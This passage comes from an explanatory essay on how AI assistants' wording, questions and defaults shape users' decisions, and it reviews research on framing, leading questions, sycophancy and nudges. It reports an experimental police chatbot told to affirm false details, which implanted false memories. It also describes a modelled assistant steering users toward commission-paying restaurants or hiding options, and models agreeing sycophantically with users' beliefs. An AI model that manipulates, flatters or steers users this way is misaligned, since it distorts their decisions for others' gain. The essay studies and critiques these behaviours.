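Cheng and colleagues offer a way to say when a presentation is bad that doesn't depend on a reference text. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use "rhetorical misalignment" for cases in which a model's way of presenting information leads people to worse decisions than the information supports. They define it as a gap between two expected payoffs, an expected payoff being the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities:

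loss = R* − R

R* is what a person could expect if she drew the correct conclusions from the information and chose accordingly. R is what she can expect from the choice she actually makes after reading the model's words.

Take a treatment that works with a probability of 0.6. The patient gains 10 if it works and loses 12 if it doesn't, and declining it is worth 0. Accepting is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

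so a patient who uses the information well accepts, and R* is 1.2. Suppose the assistant describes the evidence accurately but in alarming language, and she comes away thinking that the chance of success is only 0.5. To her, accepting now seems to be worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1

She declines and gets 0. The loss is 1.2, though the assistant told her nothing false.

How much she loses depends on how close she was to changing her mind. Accepting is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 12/22 (about 0.545). If the wording lowers her estimate from 0.6 to 0.55, she still accepts and loses nothing, but if it lowers her estimate to 0.54, she declines and loses the full 1.2. An experiment that measures only what people believe would not detect this difference.

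One weakness of the definition is that it compares the patient with an ideal reasoner. If someone misjudges probabilities whichever way a doctor or an assistant words them, they will show a loss every time, and we shouldn't attribute all of it to the wording. To isolate the effect of the wording, we would need to compare the choices of similar people who read the same information in different words.

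The human experiment by Cheng and colleagues did not make this comparison. In it, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then revise their answers. Across 939 responses, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged over the models, 2.81% of responses changed from right to wrong, and about 17% changed from wrong to right.

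Some of the harmful changes may have come from the models' errors rather than their wording. The models' answers were wrong in 35% of cases, and people who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when the model was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). In 19 cases, participants switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one. Presentation is more likely to have played a part in these cases, but people sometimes abandon a correct answer when they reconsider it on their own, and the study had no comparison group that did so.

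The participants' explanations also don't show whether the wording changed their judgements. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment, then switched because the analysis raised the possibility of unnoticed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with loss aversion. But the analysis had given the participant a new consideration, and its effect should not be counted as an effect of wording. In the most common pattern, found in 58.9% of the coded explanations, people trusted the AI as an expert source, which they might have done with any wording.

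To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers ran simulations. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro analyse each exam question, broke its analyses into single claims, and had a language model rewrite the claims in neutral language. Each of the eight models then wrote its own analysis from the same claims. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of human readers, instructing it either to reason carefully from probabilities or to show common human biases. The careful reader got about half a percentage point more questions right than the biased one with GPT-5.1's analyses, and about 6 points more with Llama-3.1-8B's. In these simulations, the larger models' wording caused almost no loss of accuracy.

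The content probably did not stay the same. If it had, the careful reader should have been about equally accurate with every model's analysis, but its accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%. Either some models dropped or garbled claims, or the careful reader was also sensitive to wording. The biased reader was a language model following instructions, so its results don't show how large the effect would be in people.

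The neutral rewriting also changed the content. One original claim was that a combination of symptoms was "pathognomonic" for a disease, meaning that it occurs in no other. The neutral version said it was "characteristic of" the disease, which is a weaker claim. If the stronger claim was correct, the rewriting removed useful evidence along with the rhetoric. In their introduction, Cheng and colleagues similarly treat "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as descriptions of identical data, although a patient can fail to improve without having any adverse effects.

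### Neutral compared with what?

Like any other reply, a summary always has a frame, but it can be more or less fair by some standard. Each study here uses a different standard.

Alessa and colleagues compare a summary with its source. This works well for a single product review, since the reader wants to know what the customer thought. It works less well when the source is slanted. A faithful summary of a company's press release will pass on the company's view of its own product.

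A peer reviewer asked Alessa and colleagues for a comparison with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. They agreed that their study can't show whether models are better or worse than people, but replied that companies use models on a scale human summarisers couldn't match, so what matters is whether the models' errors are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a shop with millions of customer reviews, but less helpful to someone choosing between a newspaper's summary of a report and an assistant's.

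*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) gives a reason to be careful about following the consensus when summarising history. Language models learn to predict which words are frequent, so they tend to reproduce the most common account, and minority accounts become harder to find as more people rely on the models. A summary that follows the majority account will seem neutral to most readers, even when the majority is wrong.

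Cheng and colleagues measure a presentation by its consequences, so they don't need a perfectly neutral text. But their method requires a known payoff for each outcome. Exam questions have correct answers, and the treatment example included the numbers 10 and −12. The woman with the job offer has no such number for living ten minutes from her father. Deciding how much that matters is a large part of the judgement she has to make, so there is no R* to compare her choice with.

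A more modest standard may be the most useful, namely that a summary is good enough if its readers decide as they would have after reading the whole text carefully. Researchers could test this by giving some people the summary and others the original, as Alessa and colleagues did, but with a random sample of summaries instead of only those that had turned positive. The standard doesn't require anyone to agree on the right decision or on neutral wording.

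To summarise a document well, an assistant needs to know what the reader is deciding. The repayment clause in the offer letter matters a great deal to someone who might leave after a year but not to someone checking her start date, so a summary that serves one of them well could fail the other. The woman asked only for the main points, so the assistant had to guess what she was trying to decide.

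## Questions: what they presuppose and who sets them

When an assistant doesn't know what a user is deciding, asking is often better than guessing, but the question can influence the decision. Suppose the assistant replies to the woman with the offer letter by asking, "When would you like to start?" Any date she gives treats the job as accepted, although she hasn't decided whether to take it.

A presupposition is something that a question takes for granted and that a direct answer accepts. "Will you miss your friends when you move?" presupposes that the listener will move, and she accepts this whether she answers yes or no. To reject it, she has to say that she may not be moving instead of answering the question. But first she has to notice the presupposition, which is harder than noticing a plain statement such as "You are going to move."

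A question can also limit the answers people give by naming alternatives. If the assistant asks someone with a job offer whether salary or location matters more to her, she may pick one without mentioning that the work looks dull. The order of questions matters too. If the first four are about money and the fifth asks how she feels about the offer, she may well talk about money again. If the assistant uses each answer to choose its next question, an early question can keep a topic out of the whole conversation.

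### "Smashed" and "contacted"

The classic demonstration that a question's wording can change its answer comes from eyewitness research. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident in writing and then answered questions, including one about how fast the cars were going. Nine students read a version that asked about the cars' speed when they "hit" each other, and each of the other four groups of nine read a different verb.

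| Verb in the question | Average estimate (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| contacted | 31.8 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| smashed | 40.8 |

A student who answers "about 40" to the "smashed" version of the question has accepted that the cars smashed into each other. The average estimate was 9 mph higher with "smashed" than with "contacted". The students had little else to rely on, because people are bad at judging speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimates were 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph, 36.2 for the one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for the two at 40.

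Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 might lean towards 40 after reading "smashed". Or the verb might change the student's memory, making the accident seem worse than it looked on film. To find out, they showed one film to another 150 students. They asked 50 of them about the speed with "smashed" and 50 with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of those who weren't asked about speed.

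This result fits the idea that the question altered the memory. It also fits the possibility that some students remembered the question better than the film and reasoned that a smash must have broken some glass. With only 50 people in each group, the true difference between the "smashed" and "hit" groups could plausibly be from about 2 to 34 percentage points.

The effect on speed estimates has not held up well. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024) lists several earlier attempts that failed to find it, and others that found it only among certain people or in certain settings. The paper also reports two new experiments, in which a total of 1,204 people watched a nine-second video of an accident. About 800 people in the first experiment answered a question with either "smashed" or "hit", and about 400 in the second answered one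 with either "smashed" or "contacted". Neither experiment showed a reliable difference in speed estimates. The participants did understand the verbs differently. When asked what each verb would imply about some other accident, people in the second experiment gave averages of 59 mph for "smashed into" and 18 mph for "contacted". They seem to have relied on what they saw when estimating the speed in the video.

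In the first experiment, Holmes and colleagues randomly assigned some people to describe the accident and others to list capital cities. The task made no difference, so putting their own account into words first did not seem to protect people from a leading question. People who wrote longer descriptions were less likely to give higher estimates after reading "smashed", but they may just have been paying closer attention.

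A single verb probably has less influence than the 1974 study suggests. That study also asked participants about broken glass a week later. Holmes and colleagues did not repeat this step, so the more surprising result remains untested on their larger sample.

### False details from a police chatbot

A question can presuppose a specific false detail, not just hint through its verb at how bad a crash was. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this with an AI interviewer in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Some participants then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

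One group answered the questions in a survey. A second group answered the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot, which followed a script. A third group had a chatbot that also commented on their answers, using a language model that the researchers had told to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot might confirm the answer, add that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and praise the witness's attention to detail. A control group went straight to the final memory test.

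The results are the average share of the five false details that people went on to remember:

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

We can use the same-day figures to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the chatbot's comments. Misleading questions in a survey doubled the rate of false memories, raising it 10.8 points above that of the control group, which was asked no questions. Moving the questions from a survey to a scripted chatbot added another 5.2 points, which could be due to chance. The generative chatbot's comments added 9.6 more. By the following week, the gap between the generative chatbot and the control group had narrowed from 25.6 points to 16.4, mostly because the control group misremembered more.

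The experiment shows what can happen when an interviewer asks questions that presuppose something false and approves of whatever the witness says. It does not show that an ordinary assistant would produce false memories at this rate, since this chatbot was given a list of misleading questions and told to agree. The result is also early, and nobody outside the group seems to have repeated it. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment with 180 people by several of the same researchers, found that a chatbot can also increase false memories by slipping misinformation into a discussion of an article. That extends the finding to another kind of conversation but doesn't replicate the interview.

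A chatbot's questions can also improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some witnesses to a mock event gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, some to a person, and some gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone. Those who had given a first account, to either the chatbot or a person, remembered more detail and were more accurate. Recalling an event soon afterwards seems to help people remember it later, provided that the questions don't add anything false.

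### What an assistant controls when it asks

Assistants may ask clarifying questions to find out what the user wants. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio gives the example of asking an assistant to suggest a restaurant. The assistant asks whether you prefer meat or fish, whether you want somewhere elegant or informal, and what your budget is. These questions are reasonable, but Banchio suggests that you may end up feeling that the assistant chose the restaurant.

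*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026), the study behind the article, presents a mathematical model of such conversations. The researchers work at Bocconi, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the research while all three were at Google. In the model, each question divides the available options into groups. The user does not yet know the individual options, but can tell how good each group is on average. She picks the group with the highest average, and the assistant divides that group again. This repeats until one option is left.

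Suppose there are four restaurants, which a customer would enjoy this much if she tried them:

| | Fish | Meat |
|---|---|---|
| Elegant | 10 | 6 |
| Informal | 0 | 6 |

If the assistant first asks "fish or meat?", the fish restaurants average 5 and the meat restaurants average 6, so she says meat and gets a 6. If it first asks "elegant or informal?", the elegant restaurants average 8 and the informal ones 3, so she says elegant, then chooses fish, and gets the 10. She answers honestly both times, and neither question contains anything false. After the first conversation she would have no reason for regret, because the meat restaurants were as good as she expected and she never found out about the elegant fish restaurant.

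The assistant in the model controls how the options are divided and in what order. The user still chooses between the groups, which gives her some protection. Each group she picks is at least as good on average as the set it came from, so she can't end up with a restaurant worse than the average of all four, which is 5.5. Therefore, no sequence of questions could lead her to the informal fish restaurant.

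An assistant with its own aims can still do well within this limit. If it earns a commission from the elegant meat restaurant, it could ask, "Would you like this one, or something else?" The restaurant is worth 6 to her and the other three average about 5.3, so she accepts. Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that doesn't know the user's tastes needs only this kind of question, which offers one recommendation against everything else. More elaborate questions would not improve the result it can guarantee itself.

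The order of its recommendations is harder to get right. Suppose three restaurants each pay the assistant's owner £3 for a booking and the fourth pays nothing. A customer values the fourth restaurant at 1, one of the paying restaurants at 1/3, and the other two at 0. If the assistant first offers her the paying restaurant she likes, the three alternatives also average 1/3, and in the model she accepts ties. If it first offers one of the two she values at 0, she refuses. The remaining alternatives to the paying restaurant she likes then average 1/2, so she refuses it too and goes to the fourth.

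The assistant doesn't know which paying restaurant she likes. If it always starts with the same one, there will be customers from whom it never earns anything. If it starts with one of the three at random, it has a one-in-three chance with every customer of this kind, so it earns £1 on average out of a possible £3. With n options, varying the order guarantees the assistant at least

1 / (n − 1)

of what it could have earned by knowing the user's tastes. A fixed order can guarantee almost nothing.

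In the article for Bocconi University, Banchio concludes that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for people who call for full transparency. But the fragility is in the assistant's ability to steer the customer. In the example, she gets her favourite restaurant exactly when the steering fails, so she has no reason to want an unpredictable assistant. The guarantee is also weak when there are many options, at about 2% with 50 restaurants. An assistant that has data on what most customers like, or on what this one chose last time, could probably earn more on average by using it than by preparing for the worst case.

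Banchio and colleagues also consider an assistant that can hide options. If the user might leave for an alternative the assistant knows nothing about, the assistant gains nothing by hiding options, because she might have stayed for one of them. If she assumes the options she sees are the only ones and never leaves, the assistant does best by showing her only the option it prefers. The assistant's control therefore depends on whether she knows that other options exist and can go elsewhere.

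The study is theoretical and involved no real users. Someone who loves one fish restaurant may answer "fish" because of it, without averaging over all the fish restaurants she could go to. Real users can also answer a question that nobody asked. She can say she wants somewhere quiet enough to talk to her father, and a decent assistant will start again from there. The model doesn't include this possibility, so it describes choosing from fixed options better than it describes a conversation.

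### Questions that help people reason

An assistant can also use questions to make someone think harder. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically sound. Some got an AI system's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, some got the same point as a question, and some got no help. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed logic than either other group.

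For example, someone might argue that moving for work is a mistake because a neighbour did it and regretted it. An AI assistant could explain that one case can't support a general rule, or it could ask whether one person's regret shows that most people who move for work will regret it. To answer the question, the reader has to do the last step of the reasoning.

The invented question is a leading one, since anybody can guess that the answer is no, and by the standards of police interviewing it is a bad question. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, a study of how to interview children, draws on earlier research that favours open requests such as "Tell me what happened" over closed questions such as "Did he touch the girl?" Open requests encourage people to recall freely, whereas closed questions can suggest something that never happened and lead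 to false memories.

The most likely reason a leading question would help with logic and harm memory is that people can check an argument while it is in front of them. If the AI's question had pointed to a flaw that wasn't there, a careful reader could have found that out by rereading the statement. The witnesses to the robbery could check only against their memories, which the question was changing. Danry and colleagues also used a system that was always right, so their experiment doesn't show how well people would cope with misleading questions.

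How an assistant responds to an answer also matters. The generative police chatbot praised witnesses for accepting a false detail, which discouraged them from reconsidering. "When would you like to start?" creates a similar problem if the assistant treats any date as a decision to accept and drafts the acceptance.

A question opens up someone's reasoning when it points to something she can examine for herself, and when an unexpected answer, including one that rejects the question, would change what happens next. It closes her reasoning when every easy answer leads to the same outcome. How broad the question is makes little difference. "What matters to you?" is very broad, but the woman with the job offer might reply "money" and forget her father. "Whom would you be leaving behind?" presupposes that there is somebody, yet it may remind her of the most important consideration. If there is nobody,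 she can say so and lose nothing.

### The user's own wording

The user speaks first in most conversations, so her words set the initial question. Her wording can affect the reply through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured how much this depends on wording in *Ask Don't Tell*. They began with 40 questions that reasonable people could answer either way, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They then wrote ten more versions of each, which expressed or denied the same claim. Some just stated it, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the belief to "the user". They put the resulting 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. Two language models scored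 every reply from 0 to 15 for traits such as flattery and excessive agreement.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. If the points refer to the full range of the scale, the difference is about 3.6 out of 15. The relative difference was much larger than 24%, because the scores for questions were so low. Sycophancy rose from plain statements to beliefs to convictions, and it was somewhat higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

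Part of the difference may follow from the way the researchers defined sycophancy, since a question gives a model less to agree with than a stated view does. That doesn't explain why "I am convinced" scored higher than a plain statement of the same claim. The topics had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether asking a question gets a more accurate reply. Language models also did all the scoring. Dubois and colleagues point out that they used artificial prompts and single replies, and that results may differ in longer conversations.

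They also found that telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy fell further when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model received only the question.

This removes the user's conviction but may keep her framing. If the woman writes "I'm convinced that the pay makes up for the move", the model would turn this into "Does the pay make up for the move?" That question is fairer, but it is still only about whether the pay outweighs the move.

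Even a yes-or-no question names an answer, and this can influence a model too. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models as described in the first section, varied which answer the question named. In one case, a man wants to sue a large chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to file the claim against. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts. The researchers asked the models whether it was a courts question, and separately whether it was a consumer question, in many wordings, with and without a "not".

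In the multiple-choice version, the models chose the correct category 55% to 62% of the time when the question named no category. When it named the correct one, accuracy rose to 70% to 90%. When it named a wrong one, accuracy fell for seven of the nine models and rose by one or two points for the other two. A misleading reason did far less damage than a misleading question. When a neutral question came with a reason favouring a wrong category, accuracy was 67% to 85%. This is oddly higher than with no reason at all, perhaps because the reasons repeated useful facts from the case.

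Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. This is a strict test, because each case had more than 54 versions. Even a model that was right 95% of the time would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases if its errors were independent (0.95^54 ≈ 0.06). The average accuracy on the yes-or-no versions is more worrying, at between 52% and 61%, when tossing a coin would get about half right. However, the models had to answer at once in a few words, and the researchers did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

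Language models are also sensitive to the equivalence framing that psychologists have studied in people. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models problems like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each problem had one version about what would be saved and another about what would be lost. All six models chose the safe option less often when they read about losses, and the gap ranged from 27 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). In studies of people given similar problems, the average gap is about 22 points.

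The researchers also let the models read up to four cards with further details, such as the cost and the worst case. In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. But it fell reliably below 10 points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and number of cards, and GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so some of the reduction may have come from new reasons to avoid it. Giving an assistant more background therefore does not reliably correct for a slanted question.

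All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording while reasoning models were not. So this weakness may not affect someone who uses a reasoning model, but we can't assume the same when they ask for advice. In another 2026 study that Chandramouli and Gernand describe, Zhang and colleagues stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. Across seven models, this changed the type of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets of prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few reversed the recommendation.

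### How an assumption comes back as confirmation

Suppose the woman is still undecided but types, "How should I tell my father that I'm moving?" She has worded the question as if the move were settled, and the assistant accepts this and drafts a kind message to her father. The message doesn't address whether she should move, because she didn't ask. But after reading a good explanation of why she is leaving, in her own voice, she may take it as support for her assumption and feel surer that leaving is right.

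The same can happen when she states a belief and asks about it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 prompts on ten topics, including abortion, climate change and gravity. In half of them, the user expressed a belief and then asked whether that belief or its opposite was true. Each belief also appeared in reverse, so "I personally believe that gravity causes objects to fall" had a counterpart in which the user denied it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would therefore agree with it half the time. The six models tended to agree with whatever the user believed, even on matters of fact.

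Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, had an AI model reply to investors' posts from the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets. Its replies were more optimistic about the investments than the replies people on the forum had written. Telling the model to respond as a professional investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap could come from a tendency to agree with the person who posted or from a tendency to be optimistic about shares in general. Either would be bad for someone who treats the reply as a second opinion on a trade they are already keen to make.

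How much harm such agreement does depends on what the user takes it to mean. Say the woman believes that her new employer is financially secure, and is 60% sure of it. If she thinks of the assistant as an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time, its agreement should raise her confidence to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

But suppose that it agrees with 90% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong. Then its agreement should raise her confidence only to

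(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 63%

If she moves to 86%, she has gained 23 points of confidence from little more than hearing her own opinion again. Next time she may write that she is convinced, the wording that produced the most sycophancy in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. In principle, each round could make her surer and the assistant more agreeable. This is an inference from separate experiments, and confirming it would require a study of whole conversations. Assistants also don't agree with everyone. Pradhan and colleagues found that models often criticised users who leaned against the side the model had picked.

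She can interrupt the loop by leaving her opinion out of the question, or by starting a new conversation and asking for the case against moving. If the assistant argues as readily against moving as for it, she has learned that its agreement meant little, though the arguments may still be worth reading. She can also ask what her question assumes. An assistant could raise this without being asked, but doing so every time would be tiresome, because someone who asks what to pack has usually decided to go.

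## Defaults and option sets

An AI assistant can propose an action and go ahead unless the user objects, like the assistant in the first section that would accept the job on Friday if the woman stayed silent. Defaults like this can change what people end up with. The default effect is the difference between the share of people who end up with an option when they have to opt out of it and the share who do when they have to opt in.

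The best-known example concerns organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that they would not be donors there unless they changed their status, and others read that they would be donors unless they changed it. The rest had no default status and had to choose.

| Default | Agreed to be a donor |
|---|---|
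| Not a donor (opt-in) | 42% |
| Donor (opt-out) | 82% |
| None | 79% |

Changing donor status took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the 40-point gap. People with no default agreed to donate about as often as those who started as donors. Most participants seem to have been willing to donate, but many of them didn't sign up when they started as non-donors.

Johnson and Goldstein found an even larger gap between European countries. Where people had to opt in to organ donation, between 4% and 28% counted as consenting (12% in Germany). Where the law presumed consent, between 86% and almost 100% did (99.98% in Austria).

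Consent on a register does not always lead to a donation, because families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and the organs may not match anyone who needs them. Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 elsewhere, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. The donation rate was therefore 16% higher under presumed consent, although consent was at least three times as common there.

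Later researchers disagree about whether changing the default raises donations. Schulze Spuentrup (2023) used the synthetic control method, which compares a country that changes its law with a weighted mix of countries that didn't, and concluded that opt-out laws considerably reduce the organ shortage but don't end it. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investing in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. But The Medical Republic's *Opt-out organ donation isn't enough to boost supply* describes a study of Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales in which donations fell by 2.6% after the change. More than 30 other countries lacked reliable data, and with only five the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase. The true effect on donations may be anywhere from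 zero to a useful increase, but it is far smaller than the effect on donor registers.

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that had begun to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically. According to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) estimates from nine American plans that, in the long run, automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6% of income. Many employees soon change jobs, and many withdraw their savings when they leave. Enrolment figures include people who stay enrolled for two years and then spend the money, even though they have saved nothing for retirement.

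### Why people keep the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out defaults. Making an option the default increased uptake by an average d of 0.68, or about 27 percentage points where people made a yes-or-no choice. That is a large effect by the standards of social psychology, but the results varied widely, and sampling error explained only about 2% of the variation. The default reliably increased uptake in 46 of the 58 sets, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two.

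Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three mechanisms:

- **Endorsement:** people take the default as advice from whoever set it.
- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- **Endowment:** people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Each additional point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an increase of about 0.32 in d. Designs that triggered endowment had effects about 0.31 larger in d than those that didn't. Ease made no measurable difference.

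Effort may still matter, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out, whereas governments and companies do. Chile, for example, once let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking, so the estimates for all three mechanisms are rough.

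Endorsement is a case of the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie described. If a company enrols its staff in a pension plan, an employee may reasonably infer that the company thinks most of them should save. This inference is weaker if she suspects the company has other motives. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. With an AI assistant, it is often unclear who set the default, since a preselected option could reflect the model's assessment of the user's needs, a commercial decision by its developer, or just the way somebody built a form.

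### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in choice architecture that steers people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. Reminders and rearranged menus are others. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and reported an average effect size of d = 0.43.

Others soon argued that the average was inflated because journals had published too few studies of nudges that failed. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several statistical models of how results go missing and got an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

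Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, replied that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless. The largest effect on food choices in the collection (d = 3.08) came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told Simmons and his colleagues that it had nothing to do with nudging. The smallest effect (d = −0.24) came from a study in which people chose from an imaginary restaurant menu that listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two is 1.42, which doesn't help predict what a new menu will do.

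A more recent reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, questions the near-zero averages on other grounds. The critics' models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so nearly all of those failures must have gone unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little, while a few do a lot and not many backfire. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

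Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 in the model used by Maier and colleagues, and 0.44 in one used by Szaszi and colleagues. These figures don't show that nudges work on average, because even if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average about 0.4. Someone planning a nudge also doesn't know in advance whether it will be among the ones that work.

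The dispute gives little reason to doubt defaults in particular. For the broad group of nudges that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive, with a corrected average of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their general pessimism, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their view is not independent support. However, both teams used a correction called trim and fill, which estimates how many results are missing from a lopsided set of studies. It lowered the average from 0.43 to 0.08 for nudges in general but raised it from 0.68 to 0.80 for defaults. Trim and fill is a crude method, but such different results would be odd if the evidence for defaults were no better than the rest.

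The objection to averages does apply to defaults, though, because the 0.68 combines pension plans, online shopping and medical decisions. We can be fairly confident that defaults often influence people, but we can't use 0.68 to predict what will happen when an assistant ticks a particular box.

### When a recommendation acts as a default

A recommendation can work like a default even when it doesn't take effect automatically. Many American courts use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial, and some of these tools also recommend what to do. Judges have a reason to follow the recommendation, because a judge who overrules it may have to answer alone for a bad result.

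McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out a model of this. Suppose that the tool recommends jail. The judge has evidence that the tool lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, and combines it with the recommendation to reach an estimate p of the chance that the defendant will offend or fail to appear. There are three possible costs:

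- J, the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved well
- R, the cost of releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear
- B, the extra blame for releasing such a person against the recommendation

The judge pays B only if the release turns out to be a mistake. The expected costs are therefore

release: p × (R + B)

jail: (1 − p) × J

Suppose a judge puts the risk at 20%, with J = 10 and R = 25. Without any blame, the expected loss is 0.2 × 25 = 5 from releasing the defendant and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from jailing him, so release is better by 3 units. Now suppose the recommendation introduces blame of B = 25. This adds 0.2 × 25 = 5 units to the expected loss from release, raising it to 10, so the judge jails the defendant while still believing that release would be better.

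We can also work out how many other defendants this affects. The judge prefers release whenever p is at or below

J / (J + R + B)

Without blame, the judge jails defendants whose risk is above 10/35, or about 29%. With blame, the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%. Defendants whose risk the judge puts between those figures go to jail because the judge fears being wrong alone. A judge who was certain that a defendant would behave well would still release him, because blame matters only if there is some chance of a mistake. The distortion is therefore worst in doubtful cases, where the judge's own evidence could be most useful.

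In the model, fear of blame can make an informative recommendation worse than no recommendation at all. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people follow a particular recommendation too readily, the tool should give it less often, and that it should give none when its prediction is uncertain. They also show that loss aversion can produce the same behaviour without fear of anyone else's reaction, if judges treat the recommended decision as their reference point. This explanation is close to the endowment mechanism for defaults.

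### Do people comply to avoid blame?

A natural experiment in Kentucky separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges there set bail over the phone in a few minutes, and could already learn whether software rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how the software calculated risk. Judges could overrule the recommendation just by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

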